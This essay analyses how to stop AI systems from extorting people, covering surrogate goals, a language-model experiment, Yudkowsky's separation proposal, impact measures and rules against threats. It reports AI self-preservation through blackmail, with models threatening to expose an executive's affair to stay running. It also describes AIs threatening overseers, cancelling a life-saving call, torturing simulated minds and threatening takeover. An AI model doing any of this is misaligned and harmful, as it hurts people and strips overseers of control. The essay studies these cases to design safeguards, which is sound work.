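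Even if both threats cost the same, Alice would be indifferent between them and might still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. But if Alice hadn't heard of the surrogate goal, or was too careless to use it, the agent would then refuse more often when real harm was at stake.

Bob also has a reason to break the condition of equal response. Once failed threats no longer harm him, he would like his agent to refuse them all, or to make bigger demands of its own. Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on these methods compares this to the way insurance can make people less careful. Others will accept a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't encourage such demands. The agenda suggests that a surrogate goal may have to be in place before the agent makes any other bargaining commitments, so that the agent has something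 to lose when it decides how hard to bargain.

Safe Pareto improvements can also work without a new goal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies agents that act through programs that can read one another's code. The programs keep their demands, but if those demands clash, they look for an outcome that all the agents prefer to the conflict. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values and another demands 80%. If they fail to agree, both will try to take over and the second will also set off a doomsday device. They could keep the same demands but agree not to use the device, which would make the conflict less bad, though it might still be terrible.

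In the contract example, suppose the supplier has an AI agent that decides whether to sign and gives weight to the safety of the director's children. Hurting them would use up 20 of the threatening AI's resources, so the supplier makes its agent care as much about the AI destroying 20 of its own resources as about the children being hurt. The threat is still worth 78 to the AI, but the expected harm to the children falls from 100 to zero. The supplier is no better protected against losing the contract on bad terms. Baumann accepts this limit and suggests using surrogate goals alongside other defences.

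### Testing surrogate goals in language models

People can't easily make themselves dread the burning of someone else's money, but designers might be able to make an AI agent act as if it dreaded this. Oesterheld and colleagues published an experimental test of this in April 2026. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money.

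The researchers first asked each model 20 times per scenario whether the target should give in to the ordinary threat. They then added the surrogate goal and asked about the surrogate threat. A model that answered yes 12 times out of 20 for the threat to spread rumours should also answer yes about 12 times for the threat to burn money.

They compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and ask the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or extra training, on examples of the desired responses. The third used three prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The fourth used the same three steps, but with a model fine-tuned to do the translating. The advantage of the three-step methods is that the model choosing the response isn't told that the threat was only to burn money, so it has no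 reason to take the threat less seriously.

Each method's score was the average squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in, so a score of 0.001 would mean a gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning matched the two probabilities most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt was much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left the models' responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged.

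To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire or an art installation. A surrogate goal shouldn't make an agent waste effort preventing such losses.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Approximate change in behaviour when nobody was making a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | A bit over 5% |
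| Fine-tuning | Best | 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

When the models did not write out their reasoning, the simple prompt changed their behaviour by more than 10%. It also made Claude 3 Opus considerably worse on standard ability tests, mostly because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's results. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on those tests. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

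The comparison between the two best methods is weak. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024, and it was far behind the leading models by the time the paper appeared. When they tried the three-step method on GPT-3.5, the model refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

The test also covers only one of the three conditions. The researchers chose threats of equal cost and measured whether the models responded equally, but the test included no threatener who had to believe in the surrogate goal or decide whether to use it. The models' willingness to give in also came partly from their instructions. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, which would have made matching trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The researchers therefore told the models to give in to highly effective threats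 and ignore silly ones. The experiment shows that designers can make a language model treat two threats alike, which is necessary for a surrogate goal to work but not enough.

### Keeping AI away from fates worse than death

If an AI knows exactly what people value, it also knows what they would most hate. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that designers should stay far away from any AI design that could produce outcomes worse than death. He calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be worse than killing everyone quickly and filling the universe with paperclips.

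Suppose an AI contains a perfect description, V, of what people value. One error that reversed the sign of V would make the AI pursue −V, the worst world by human standards. Extortion could lead to that world without any error. If the AI protects V and might give in to threats, the most effective threat against it is to bring about the worst outcome V describes. An AI that cares about people in such detail therefore gives an extorter a reason to hurt them.

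Yudkowsky considered a version of the surrogate goal as a remedy. Designers could add a term, W, to the AI's goals so that the worst possible event is the existence of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. An extorter would then threaten to make the paper, and an AI with its goals reversed would fill the universe with paper instead of suffering. He thought this would fail because nobody would make the paper unless W existed, so the AI would leave W out of any successor it built. Baumann replies that the AI could also be made to value keeping W, though he isn't sure how best to do this.

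Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to build early AIs for limited tasks, without a full description of human values and especially of what people dislike more than death. If such an AI learned from examples labelled by people, they would label both death and anything worse as "bad". Reversing the sign of the AI's goal might then lead it to kill everyone, but it wouldn't single out torture. Yudkowsky thinks an AI's design can be kept far from one that would cause fates worse than death because those fates are a narrow set of outcomes, whereas any AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it.

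This is hard to apply to language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing, including crime reports, war memoirs and novels about kidnapping. From these a model can learn what a parent fears most. The models that blackmailed Kyle Johnson readily identified his affair as leverage. Developers could try to remove such material, but a model with no information about suffering would respond poorly to medical questions or a frightened customer's email. It might also learn what a target fears from the target's own messages.

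In Yudkowsky's defence, knowing about suffering is different from having a goal that ranks it. A language model can describe torture without having a goal that refers to it, and reversing the sign of a goal about contracts wouldn't make the model seek torture. Separating suffering from an AI's goals, though not from its knowledge, could still protect against accidents, and it would give outsiders less to threaten the AI with. It wouldn't stop the AI from making threats of its own, since the AI would only need to know what its target fears.

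The single label also conflicts with penalties for harm to other people. If death and torture count as equally bad, a crueler threat carries no higher penalty, so an AI that was going to threaten someone's life would have no reason to avoid threatening torture instead. A more detailed scale would give it a reason, but the AI would also learn from the scale which outcomes are worst.

### People whom nobody represents

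The target decides whether to refuse a threat, but the hostage bears the risk. The director at least cares about her children. But an AI could also hurt a stranger whom nobody would bargain for, to show the director that it was serious. Similarly, Jenkins notes that kidnappers holding many captives may kill some to put pressure on those negotiating for the rest. A policy of refusal protects the stranger only if the AI expects refusal from nearly everyone it could threaten, because one target who might give in is enough to make hurting the stranger worthwhile.

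A surrogate goal can protect someone who has no say in the bargaining. If an agent cares about simulated minds, for example, its designers could make it care equally about the threatener wasting the same amount of computing power, so that no mind would have to suffer when a threat failed. But the designers would have to think of this in advance, because simulated minds are most at risk when the agent cares about them and its surrogate goal leaves them out. The 2026 experiment didn't test this, because the models were instructed to work only for their user and ignore everyone else's preferences.

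The threatening AI could also bypass the agent and write to the director herself, who has no surrogate goal, or it could choose a victim whom several people love. Baumann discusses a family whose members adopt different surrogate goals. A threat to kill one of them still frightens the whole family, while a threat against a surrogate goal frightens only the person who adopted it, so the threatener may prefer the original threat. The family could coordinate its surrogate goals, but Baumann doesn't know how a large number of agents would do this.

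Yudkowsky's separation doesn't need anyone to act for the victim. An AI that couldn't work out which fates are worse than death couldn't deliberately choose one for a stranger, a child or a simulated mind. That would be the broadest protection of the three, but it requires the AI to lack knowledge that today's language models already have.

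## What requirement would be enough to rule extortion out?

None of Turner's desiderata covers extortion, which Wei Dai had asked about. Most of the obvious additions either allow some threats or protect no one until the damage is done. A ban on threats comes closest to working, but designers would have to specify which demands are legitimate.

### The 2018 list

Some of the 16 items on Turner's list are meant to keep the measure general. It should work with any goal, in any environment and with any way of representing the world, and it shouldn't depend on human values. The penalty should also grow with the size of an impact and with how hard the impact is to reverse.

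Other items close loopholes. The AI shouldn't be able to escape the penalty by getting people to act for it, building a powerful successor, or "offsetting", which means making the world look as if the AI had never acted. In one example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks after all. The measure should also keep the AI correctable and safe to shut down, without giving it a reason to stop people from changing things.

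The remaining items concern whether designers could rely on the measure. They should be able to compute it, know how much impact it allows before they switch the AI on, and trust it without listing every way it could fail. It should also rest on one clear idea, and an AI that follows it should have understandable reasons for what it does.

The items about successors and about using other people would help if an AI had someone else carry out its threat. But they limit only impact, and nothing on the list makes a child's pain count as an impact, because the list excludes human values from the measure.

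Turner doubted that the list should cover a temporary harm like extortion, and Dai thought it should. The disagreement matters less if the requirement applies to the whole AI system. Even if Turner is right that an impact measure is the wrong tool, designers would still need something else to stop the AI from threatening people.

In July 2020 Turner added a note that he no longer endorsed grading impact measures this way. By 2019 he was already suggesting that researchers start from what can go wrong when people give an AI a goal and then correct it. He named two failures. The AI could make what people want impossible or harder to get, or it could gain so much power that they can't correct it. Extorting one contract from a sales director causes neither failure on a large scale, so this approach doesn't clearly cover it either.

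### Five candidates

Dai, Turner and Rohin Shah, the researcher behind the *Alignment Newsletter*, all made suggestions in the 2018 discussion that could serve as requirements. Tightening their wording and adding a ban on threats gives five candidates:

- No catastrophe: the plan that the AI ranks highest never leaves people permanently unable to achieve their goals or to correct the AI.
- Recovery: whatever the AI does, people can later regain the abilities they would have had without it.
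- No extreme suffering: the AI never causes suffering above a stated severity.
- No threats: the AI never announces that it will make someone worse off than they would otherwise have been unless they comply with a demand.
- No extinction, but useful: the safeguard rules out every plan that would kill everyone, and still lets the AI do most of what people already use AI for.

The table applies each candidate literally to the contract example. It assumes that the children would recover from any injuries.

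| What the AI does | No catastrophe | Recovery | No extreme suffering | No threats | No extinction, but useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Should be blocked* | | | | | |
| Threatens its overseers so that they leave it running | Depends | Depends | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Threatens the director and forbids her to tell anyone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Sets up a machine that will hurt her children unless she signs, and tells her | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Blocked | Allowed |
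| Torments simulated people until she signs | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Blocked | Allowed |
| Gets another AI to threaten her and carry out the threat | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Depends | Allowed |
| Makes a threat that it never carries out, because she signs | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| *Should be allowed* | | | | | |
| Says it will buy elsewhere unless she cuts her price | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |
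| Warns that a storm will delay the parts unless she ships early | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Says it will sue unless her company pays a debt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |
| Says it will report dangerous brakes unless her company recalls them | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Depends | Allowed |

A ban on threats would allow the storm warning, which is worded like a threat, because the AI doesn't control the storm. It would also allow reporting the brakes without demanding anything.

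A ban on extinction would not block any of the six harmful cases. The first two candidates could block only the threat to the overseers, and only if it made them permanently lose control of the AI. In the version Dai described, the overseers could still turn the AI off when they would have done so anyway, so those candidates might not block the threat.

A ban on extreme suffering stops the AI from carrying out a threat itself, but not from making one. Every such threat would then be a bluff, but the director wouldn't know that unless she knew about the ban and trusted it.

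### Harm that people recover from

Turner's standard of recovery covers what people can do afterwards, but not what they suffer in the meantime. It is sensible for a broken vase or a lost game of Go. But if the AI terrifies two children for a week and they later recover, the standard leaves out the week of terror.

In the 2018 discussion, one commenter imagined an AI that turns the Earth into diamond mines, notices that there are no humans left, and puts them back. The commenter agreed that the AI should never start such a plan, but argued that it should certainly repair the damage once it had. Turner worried that calling the whole sequence low impact would permit almost anything, as long as the AI cleaned up afterwards. He thought impact should include everything that happens along the way as well as the final result.

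Both of them have a point, and the same goes for extortion. If an AI has hurt a child, we want it to pay for her treatment, but planning to pay for excellent treatment shouldn't entitle an AI to hurt her. AUP does add up its penalties along the way, but those penalties measure changes in the AI's abilities, so Turner's principle would need a different measure to protect the child.

"Catastrophe" is also too broad a category. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, give it a precise meaning. They start with V, the value that the designer can expect if people deploy the AI, judged by the designer's own preferences. They compare it with two other values. The baseline value is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the AI. The orthogonal value is what the designer would get from a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences,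 such as a computer-game world in which someone has replaced the players' city with random blocks. Performance is catastrophic to degree η if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In one example, an agent moves around a grid with one place the designer likes and one the designer dislikes. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so at a degree of 0.5, performance would be catastrophic at 3.9 or below.

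Suppose the same numbers described a whole society, and hurting two children reduced the total by 0.01. Performance would fall to 7.79, still far above 3.9. If the contract also brought benefits worth 0.02, the total would be above the baseline, and by this definition the AI would have done no damage. This is possible because the definition uses averages and totals, in which one person's gain can offset another person's agony.

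Marklund and colleagues are concerned with AI that causes a catastrophe as a by-product, and don't claim to cover deliberate cruelty. They contrast people who cut down a rainforest with people who torture the animals in it on purpose. An extorting AI fits neither description, because it hurts people on purpose but doesn't aim to make the world worse. If it did this on a large enough scale, and the designer cared enough about suffering, the total would eventually fall far enough to count as a catastrophe, but one family's suffering wouldn't lower it that far.

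### Why the AI also has to be useful

A designer can easily prevent every threat by preventing the AI from doing anything. Shah used this to show that Turner's list was incomplete. Suppose an AI can score at most 1 on its task and scores 0 for doing nothing. If the designer adds a penalty of 2 to every action except doing nothing, even a perfect result scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the AI always does nothing.

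Shah argued that this penalty meets every item on the list except the requirement that it rest on a natural idea. He granted that it arguably fails two more, because it penalizes a tiny impact as much as a huge one, but he defended counting those as met because the AI never gets to choose a larger or less reversible impact over a smaller one. In a comment under *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he made the same point with a penalty of 1.01, just enough to outweigh a perfect score.

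Turner answered that the penalty doesn't meet the list of desiderata, as Shah had partly admitted, and that nobody had found a goal that an agent using AUP couldn't achieve in some low-impact way. But he accepted that "able to do reasonable things" might belong on the list. A requirement meant to rule out extortion clearly needs this condition, because without it an AI that never sends a message would count as the safest possible.

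Shah suspected that the problem was broader than one missing item. He argued that any notion of impact will depend on human values, fail to prevent some catastrophe, or stop the AI from doing anything useful. Turner asked for an example of a terrible outcome with a small objective impact and said he had not yet seen one. He also wondered whether anyone could ever prove the criticism wrong. Later he suggested, with little confidence, that a measure could have at most two of three properties: large useful effects, no built-in picture of the world, and few or no assumptions about values.

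Another commenter questioned whether terrible outcomes involve more impact than good ones. Turner credits this objection to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in a footnote to his post *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Christiano expected people to want AI that designs agreements, manages new technologies and negotiates with others, all of which is meant to change the world a great deal. He thought the most likely disaster was a gradual one, in which AI makes the world more and more complicated until people can no longer steer it. He asked in what sense this would have a larger objective impact than the work people wanted done.

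Turner replied that limiting each AI's impact could slow this process and prevent any single AI from suddenly becoming much more capable. That's a reasonable answer to worries about gradual loss of control. It doesn't help much with the sales director, because an honest negotiation and a successful threat both end with her signing and the parts arriving. If the measure leaves out what she and her children go through, there is little difference between the two for it to penalize.

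Extortion that uses simulated people may also be the example Turner asked for. If they can suffer, tormenting a billion of them is a terrible outcome, yet it might add nothing to AUP's penalty. Turner treated such cases as a separate problem, but a requirement meant to exclude extortion must cover them.

### Tiny risks of terrible suffering

Nearly everything an AI does carries some risk of causing extreme suffering, so the requirement "never cause extreme suffering" would forbid nearly everything if "never" means that any chance is too high. For example, if each delivery of parts by truck has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash in which the driver burns to death, the AI can't order the parts.

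Designers could instead tell the AI to make the chance of extortion as low as possible before it considers anything else. The AI would then pay any price to use a delivery company whose risk was one in 1,000,001 rather than one in 1,000,000. Its task would affect its choice only when two options were exactly equally safe, which would hardly ever happen.

A limit on risk is more practical. For example, the AI might be allowed to take any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing extreme suffering. But if it took ten million actions just below that limit, we'd expect about ten of them to cause extreme suffering. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined risk of everything the AI does over some period, and designers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

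A limit on risk would also fail to stop bluffs, though it would block most sincere threats. If the AI carried out half of the threats that people refused, it could threaten the director only if it was at least 99.9998% sure that she would sign. But a bluff carries no risk of the AI hurting her children, so the limit would allow it however unlikely she was to give in. An AI that got better at predicting people could also make sincere threats more often, much as it could lower a penalty on expected harm.

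These problems come from treating deliberate and accidental suffering alike. The parts would still arrive if trucks never crashed, but the threat wouldn't work if the director knew that nobody would hurt her children. Designers could therefore limit accidental risks and separately forbid any plan that relies on suffering or on someone's fear of it.

Some uncertainty would remain, because the AI may not know how people will take its messages. The director might read an innocent remark about her daughter's school as a threat. But the AI wouldn't be relying on her fear, and it could easily reword the message.

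### Causing suffering and failing to prevent it

A ban on causing suffering is different from a goal of reducing it. Turner's view that people want as little extreme suffering as possible fits the goal, while Dai's point about responsibility fits the ban.

An AI with the goal of reducing suffering is easy to exploit. Suppose a rival AI threatens to torment a thousand simulated people unless it gets the manufacturer's passwords. An AI that wants as little suffering as possible, and believes the threat, has a strong reason to hand over the passwords. It might also threaten people itself, or hurt ten of them if that would stop the rival from tormenting a thousand. It could even decide to watch and control everyone who might ever hurt someone.

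An AI that is forbidden to cause suffering, but not required to prevent it, has less reason to give in when a rival threatens to torment simulated people. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the rival has caused the suffering. The rule also forbids the AI to hurt ten people to save a thousand, and gives it no reason to police everyone else.

But a threatener may still exploit the rule. The rival could say it has set up a machine that will hurt someone as soon as the AI sends its next invoice. If sending the invoice counts as causing the suffering, the AI has to stop sending invoices. Designers could hold the rival responsible for harm it has deliberately tied to the AI's ordinary work, but they would have to make sure the AI couldn't use the same excuse for a machine or helper it had set up itself.

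The rule also doesn't require the AI to help anyone. In the 2025 experiments, some models cancelled an automatic call that would have saved Kyle Johnson from suffocating. A ban on causing death would have forbidden that, but it wouldn't have required the AI to call an ambulance if the building had no automatic alarm. Designers would probably want a separate duty to help in an emergency. A weak or narrow duty would be harder to exploit than a goal of preventing all suffering.

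### Which threats should a ban cover?

A ban on threats blocks most of the harmful cases in the table, but it may also block ordinary demands. Philosophers have argued about this problem since Nozick's 1969 essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Coercion* sets out his conditions. Roughly, one person coerces another into not doing something if he tells her he will make doing it worse for her, she believes him, and this is at least part of why she doesn't do it.

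On Nozick's account, a threat that the target defies isn't coercion. Most later writers agree, but a rule for an AI should also cover threats that fail. The AI has to decide whether to send the message before it knows whether the director will sign, and she and her family may suffer either way. According to the encyclopedia article, whether a threat works may depend only on the target's mood.

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* separates accounts based on how the target's situation changes from accounts based on what the coercer does. A rule for an AI has to be mainly about the coercer, because the rule can control only the AI's own conduct. It should cover both attempts and bluffs.

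The rule still needs a baseline, since a threat makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. The three obvious choices give different answers:

| What the AI says | Compared with the AI doing nothing | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with how the AI ought to treat people |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sign or your children will get hurt" | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| "Pay what you owe or we'll sue" | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
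| "Cut your price or we'll cancel our regular order" | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |
| "Sign and we'll start paying your invoices on time", after years of late payment | Not a threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| "Keep me running or I'll reveal your affair" | Threat | Threat | Disputed |

Doing nothing is the easiest baseline to compute, but it would stop the AI from collecting debts or changing suppliers. The normal course of events is a better baseline for those cases, but the AI can change what is normal. In the invoice example, the AI has been breaking its agreement for so long that keeping it looks like a favour. Similarly, Nozick's slave owner beats his slave every day, so a day without a beating looks like a gift.

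To deal with this, David Zimmerman proposed comparing an offer with what the person would have faced without the offerer's interference. He imagined a destitute man on an island whose only possible employer offers him barely enough to live on. The wage improves the man's situation, but the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats, so Zimmerman concluded that the offer was coercive. For an AI, the comparison would leave out any disadvantage that the AI had itself created. An offer to unlock a company's files would then count as coercive if the AI had locked them.

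Another suggestion is to use the target's preferences as the baseline. Michael Gorr argued that if people's preferences matter when the other baselines disagree, they should matter all the time. But most people would prefer free electricity, and many workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing. Cutting off a customer who won't pay would then count as coercion, as the encyclopedia article objects, and an AI under this rule could ask very little of anyone.

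The moral baseline seems the most promising. In Alan Wertheimer's version, a proposal is coercive if the proposer intends to leave the target worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and the target has no reasonable choice but to give in. The threat to the children clearly meets both conditions. The demand to pay a debt fails the first, because the debtor has no right to keep the money.

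Wertheimer's test about reasonable choice should probably be weaker in a safeguard than it is in law. The legal version makes sense for a court deciding whether to enforce a contract, but a threat to break someone's finger is bad even if she could reasonably refuse. Some version of the test is still useful for trivial cases. In an experiment on bargaining agents, Oesterheld and colleagues gave the models an example of a car buyer who demands a $10,000 discount and threatens to write a bad review otherwise. They classed the threat as ineffective because a review would rarely cost the salesman that much. An AI that made this threat would be rude and possibly dishonest, but it would still leave the salesman a reasonable choice.

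### Blackmail and other disputed cases

Blackmail is difficult for a moral baseline because the blackmailer may have a right to do what he threatens. An AI that revealed an executive's affair might break no law. Mitchell Berman and others argue that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. This principle explains why the AI may not threaten the director's children, but it could permit blackmail whenever revealing the secret would be permissible.

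Stephen White argues instead that a threat makes the target responsible for whether the threatener carries it out, and that this is often a burden she shouldn't have to bear. Kyle Johnson's affair had nothing to do with whether his company should replace its email agent. By connecting the two, the AI made him choose between his duty to the company and his marriage.

White's argument suggests an extra condition: an AI may attach an unwelcome consequence to a demand only if the consequence is a recognised remedy for the matter the demand concerns. It may threaten to sue to collect a debt. If its overseers have authorised it to report safety defects to the regulator, it may tell a supplier that it will report dangerous brakes unless the supplier recalls them. It must not offer to keep quiet about the brakes in return for a discount, even though the threatened report is the same.

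This condition would block Johnson's blackmail whether or not we think it is wrong to reveal an affair. It would also block some harmless proposals, such as an AI saying it would skip the supplier's annual dinner unless the parts came on time. That is a small loss, and designers could add an exception for trivial consequences.

Designers who don't want to rely on a full theory of rights could start with a few basic protections. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) uses the capability approach, which judges how well someone's life is going by what she is able to do and be. It sets thresholds for things such as life, bodily health and bodily integrity, and notes that serious threats usually involve pushing someone below one of them. A rule against threatening to push anyone below a threshold would protect the children and be fairly easy to state, but it wouldn't stop the blackmail of Johnson, which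 threatened his reputation and not his health.

The same paper gives an example that people would dispute more. A company that controls access to essential services can make users give up personal data by threatening to lock them out, and might call this an ordinary condition of service. Similarly, Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* discusses whether capitalist employment is coercive, and notes that some people who favour a moral baseline would object to basing it only on prior rights and would also want to consider what would be best overall.

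We can forbid an AI to threaten children without first settling the ethics of wages. If a demand is disputed, the AI could ask its overseers for permission or not make the demand. This would make the AI somewhat less useful, and its overseers might approve demands they shouldn't, but they would at least decide knowingly.

### A combination that passes

None of the five candidates is enough alone. A combination of four rules would give the right answer in all ten cases in the first table:

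- The AI doesn't try to influence anyone by making them expect harm from it or from anyone acting as part of its plan. The only exceptions are trivial consequences and recognised remedies for the matter that the demand is about.
- It doesn't use severe suffering as a means, whether it acts directly, sets up a machine or relies on someone else. This covers any mind that might plausibly be able to suffer. A separate limit applies to accidental risks.
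- It leaves people able to correct it and to recover from its mistakes.
- It can still do the ordinary work that people want from it.

The rule about influence blocks the threat to the overseers and the secret threat to the director, whether or not she signs. It also covers threats that the AI makes through a helper, if they are part of its plan. For example, the AI couldn't tell another AI to get the signature "whatever it takes" if it expected the other AI to threaten her.

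The rule about suffering is still necessary, because an AI can benefit from causing suffering without making a demand. It might hurt one supplier to make others more cooperative, or torment a simulated copy of the director to find out what frightens her. The rule also forbids the AI from setting up the machine that would hurt her children, even if it never mentions the machine to her.

The rule would still allow price negotiations, storm warnings, lawsuits and safety reports. Cancelling a regular order counts as a recognised remedy when the price is too high, because customers are free to buy elsewhere. Designers would have to write such judgements into the rule or teach them to the AI.

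These rules are not value-neutral, so using them means accepting the part of Shah's dilemma that Turner had hoped to avoid. To follow them, the AI must know which harms are severe, which minds might be able to suffer, which remedies law and custom allow, and how a person is likely to understand a message. Turner raises the possibility in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* that a measure will miss important effects if the AI can't predict events about as well as a person can. For example, an AI that doesn't understand parents well might not realise that it had frightened one.

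Turner argued against relying on this sort of knowledge. If a measure could reliably detect every bad change, he said, designers could reverse it and have an AI that pursued good changes. Building the measure would then be as hard as giving the AI the right values, so it would offer no extra safety.

That argument works against a complete measure of good and bad, but not against a short list of forbidden methods. If we reversed the ban on threats and told an AI to make threats as rare as possible, an empty planet might meet that goal, so the AI would clearly not have learned human values. The ban must therefore contain much less information than a full account of what people want, and designers might get it right even if they got the AI's main goal wrong.

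Krakovna, one of the researchers who devised relative reachability, made a similar point in reply to Turner's post. She thought an impact measure should be easier to design than a system that learns all of human values, and didn't consider value neutrality important in itself. The four rules probably meet that standard for violence, kidnapping and ordinary blackmail, since laws and court decisions already describe these in detail. They may not meet it for simulated minds, because nobody yet knows which programs, if any, can suffer.
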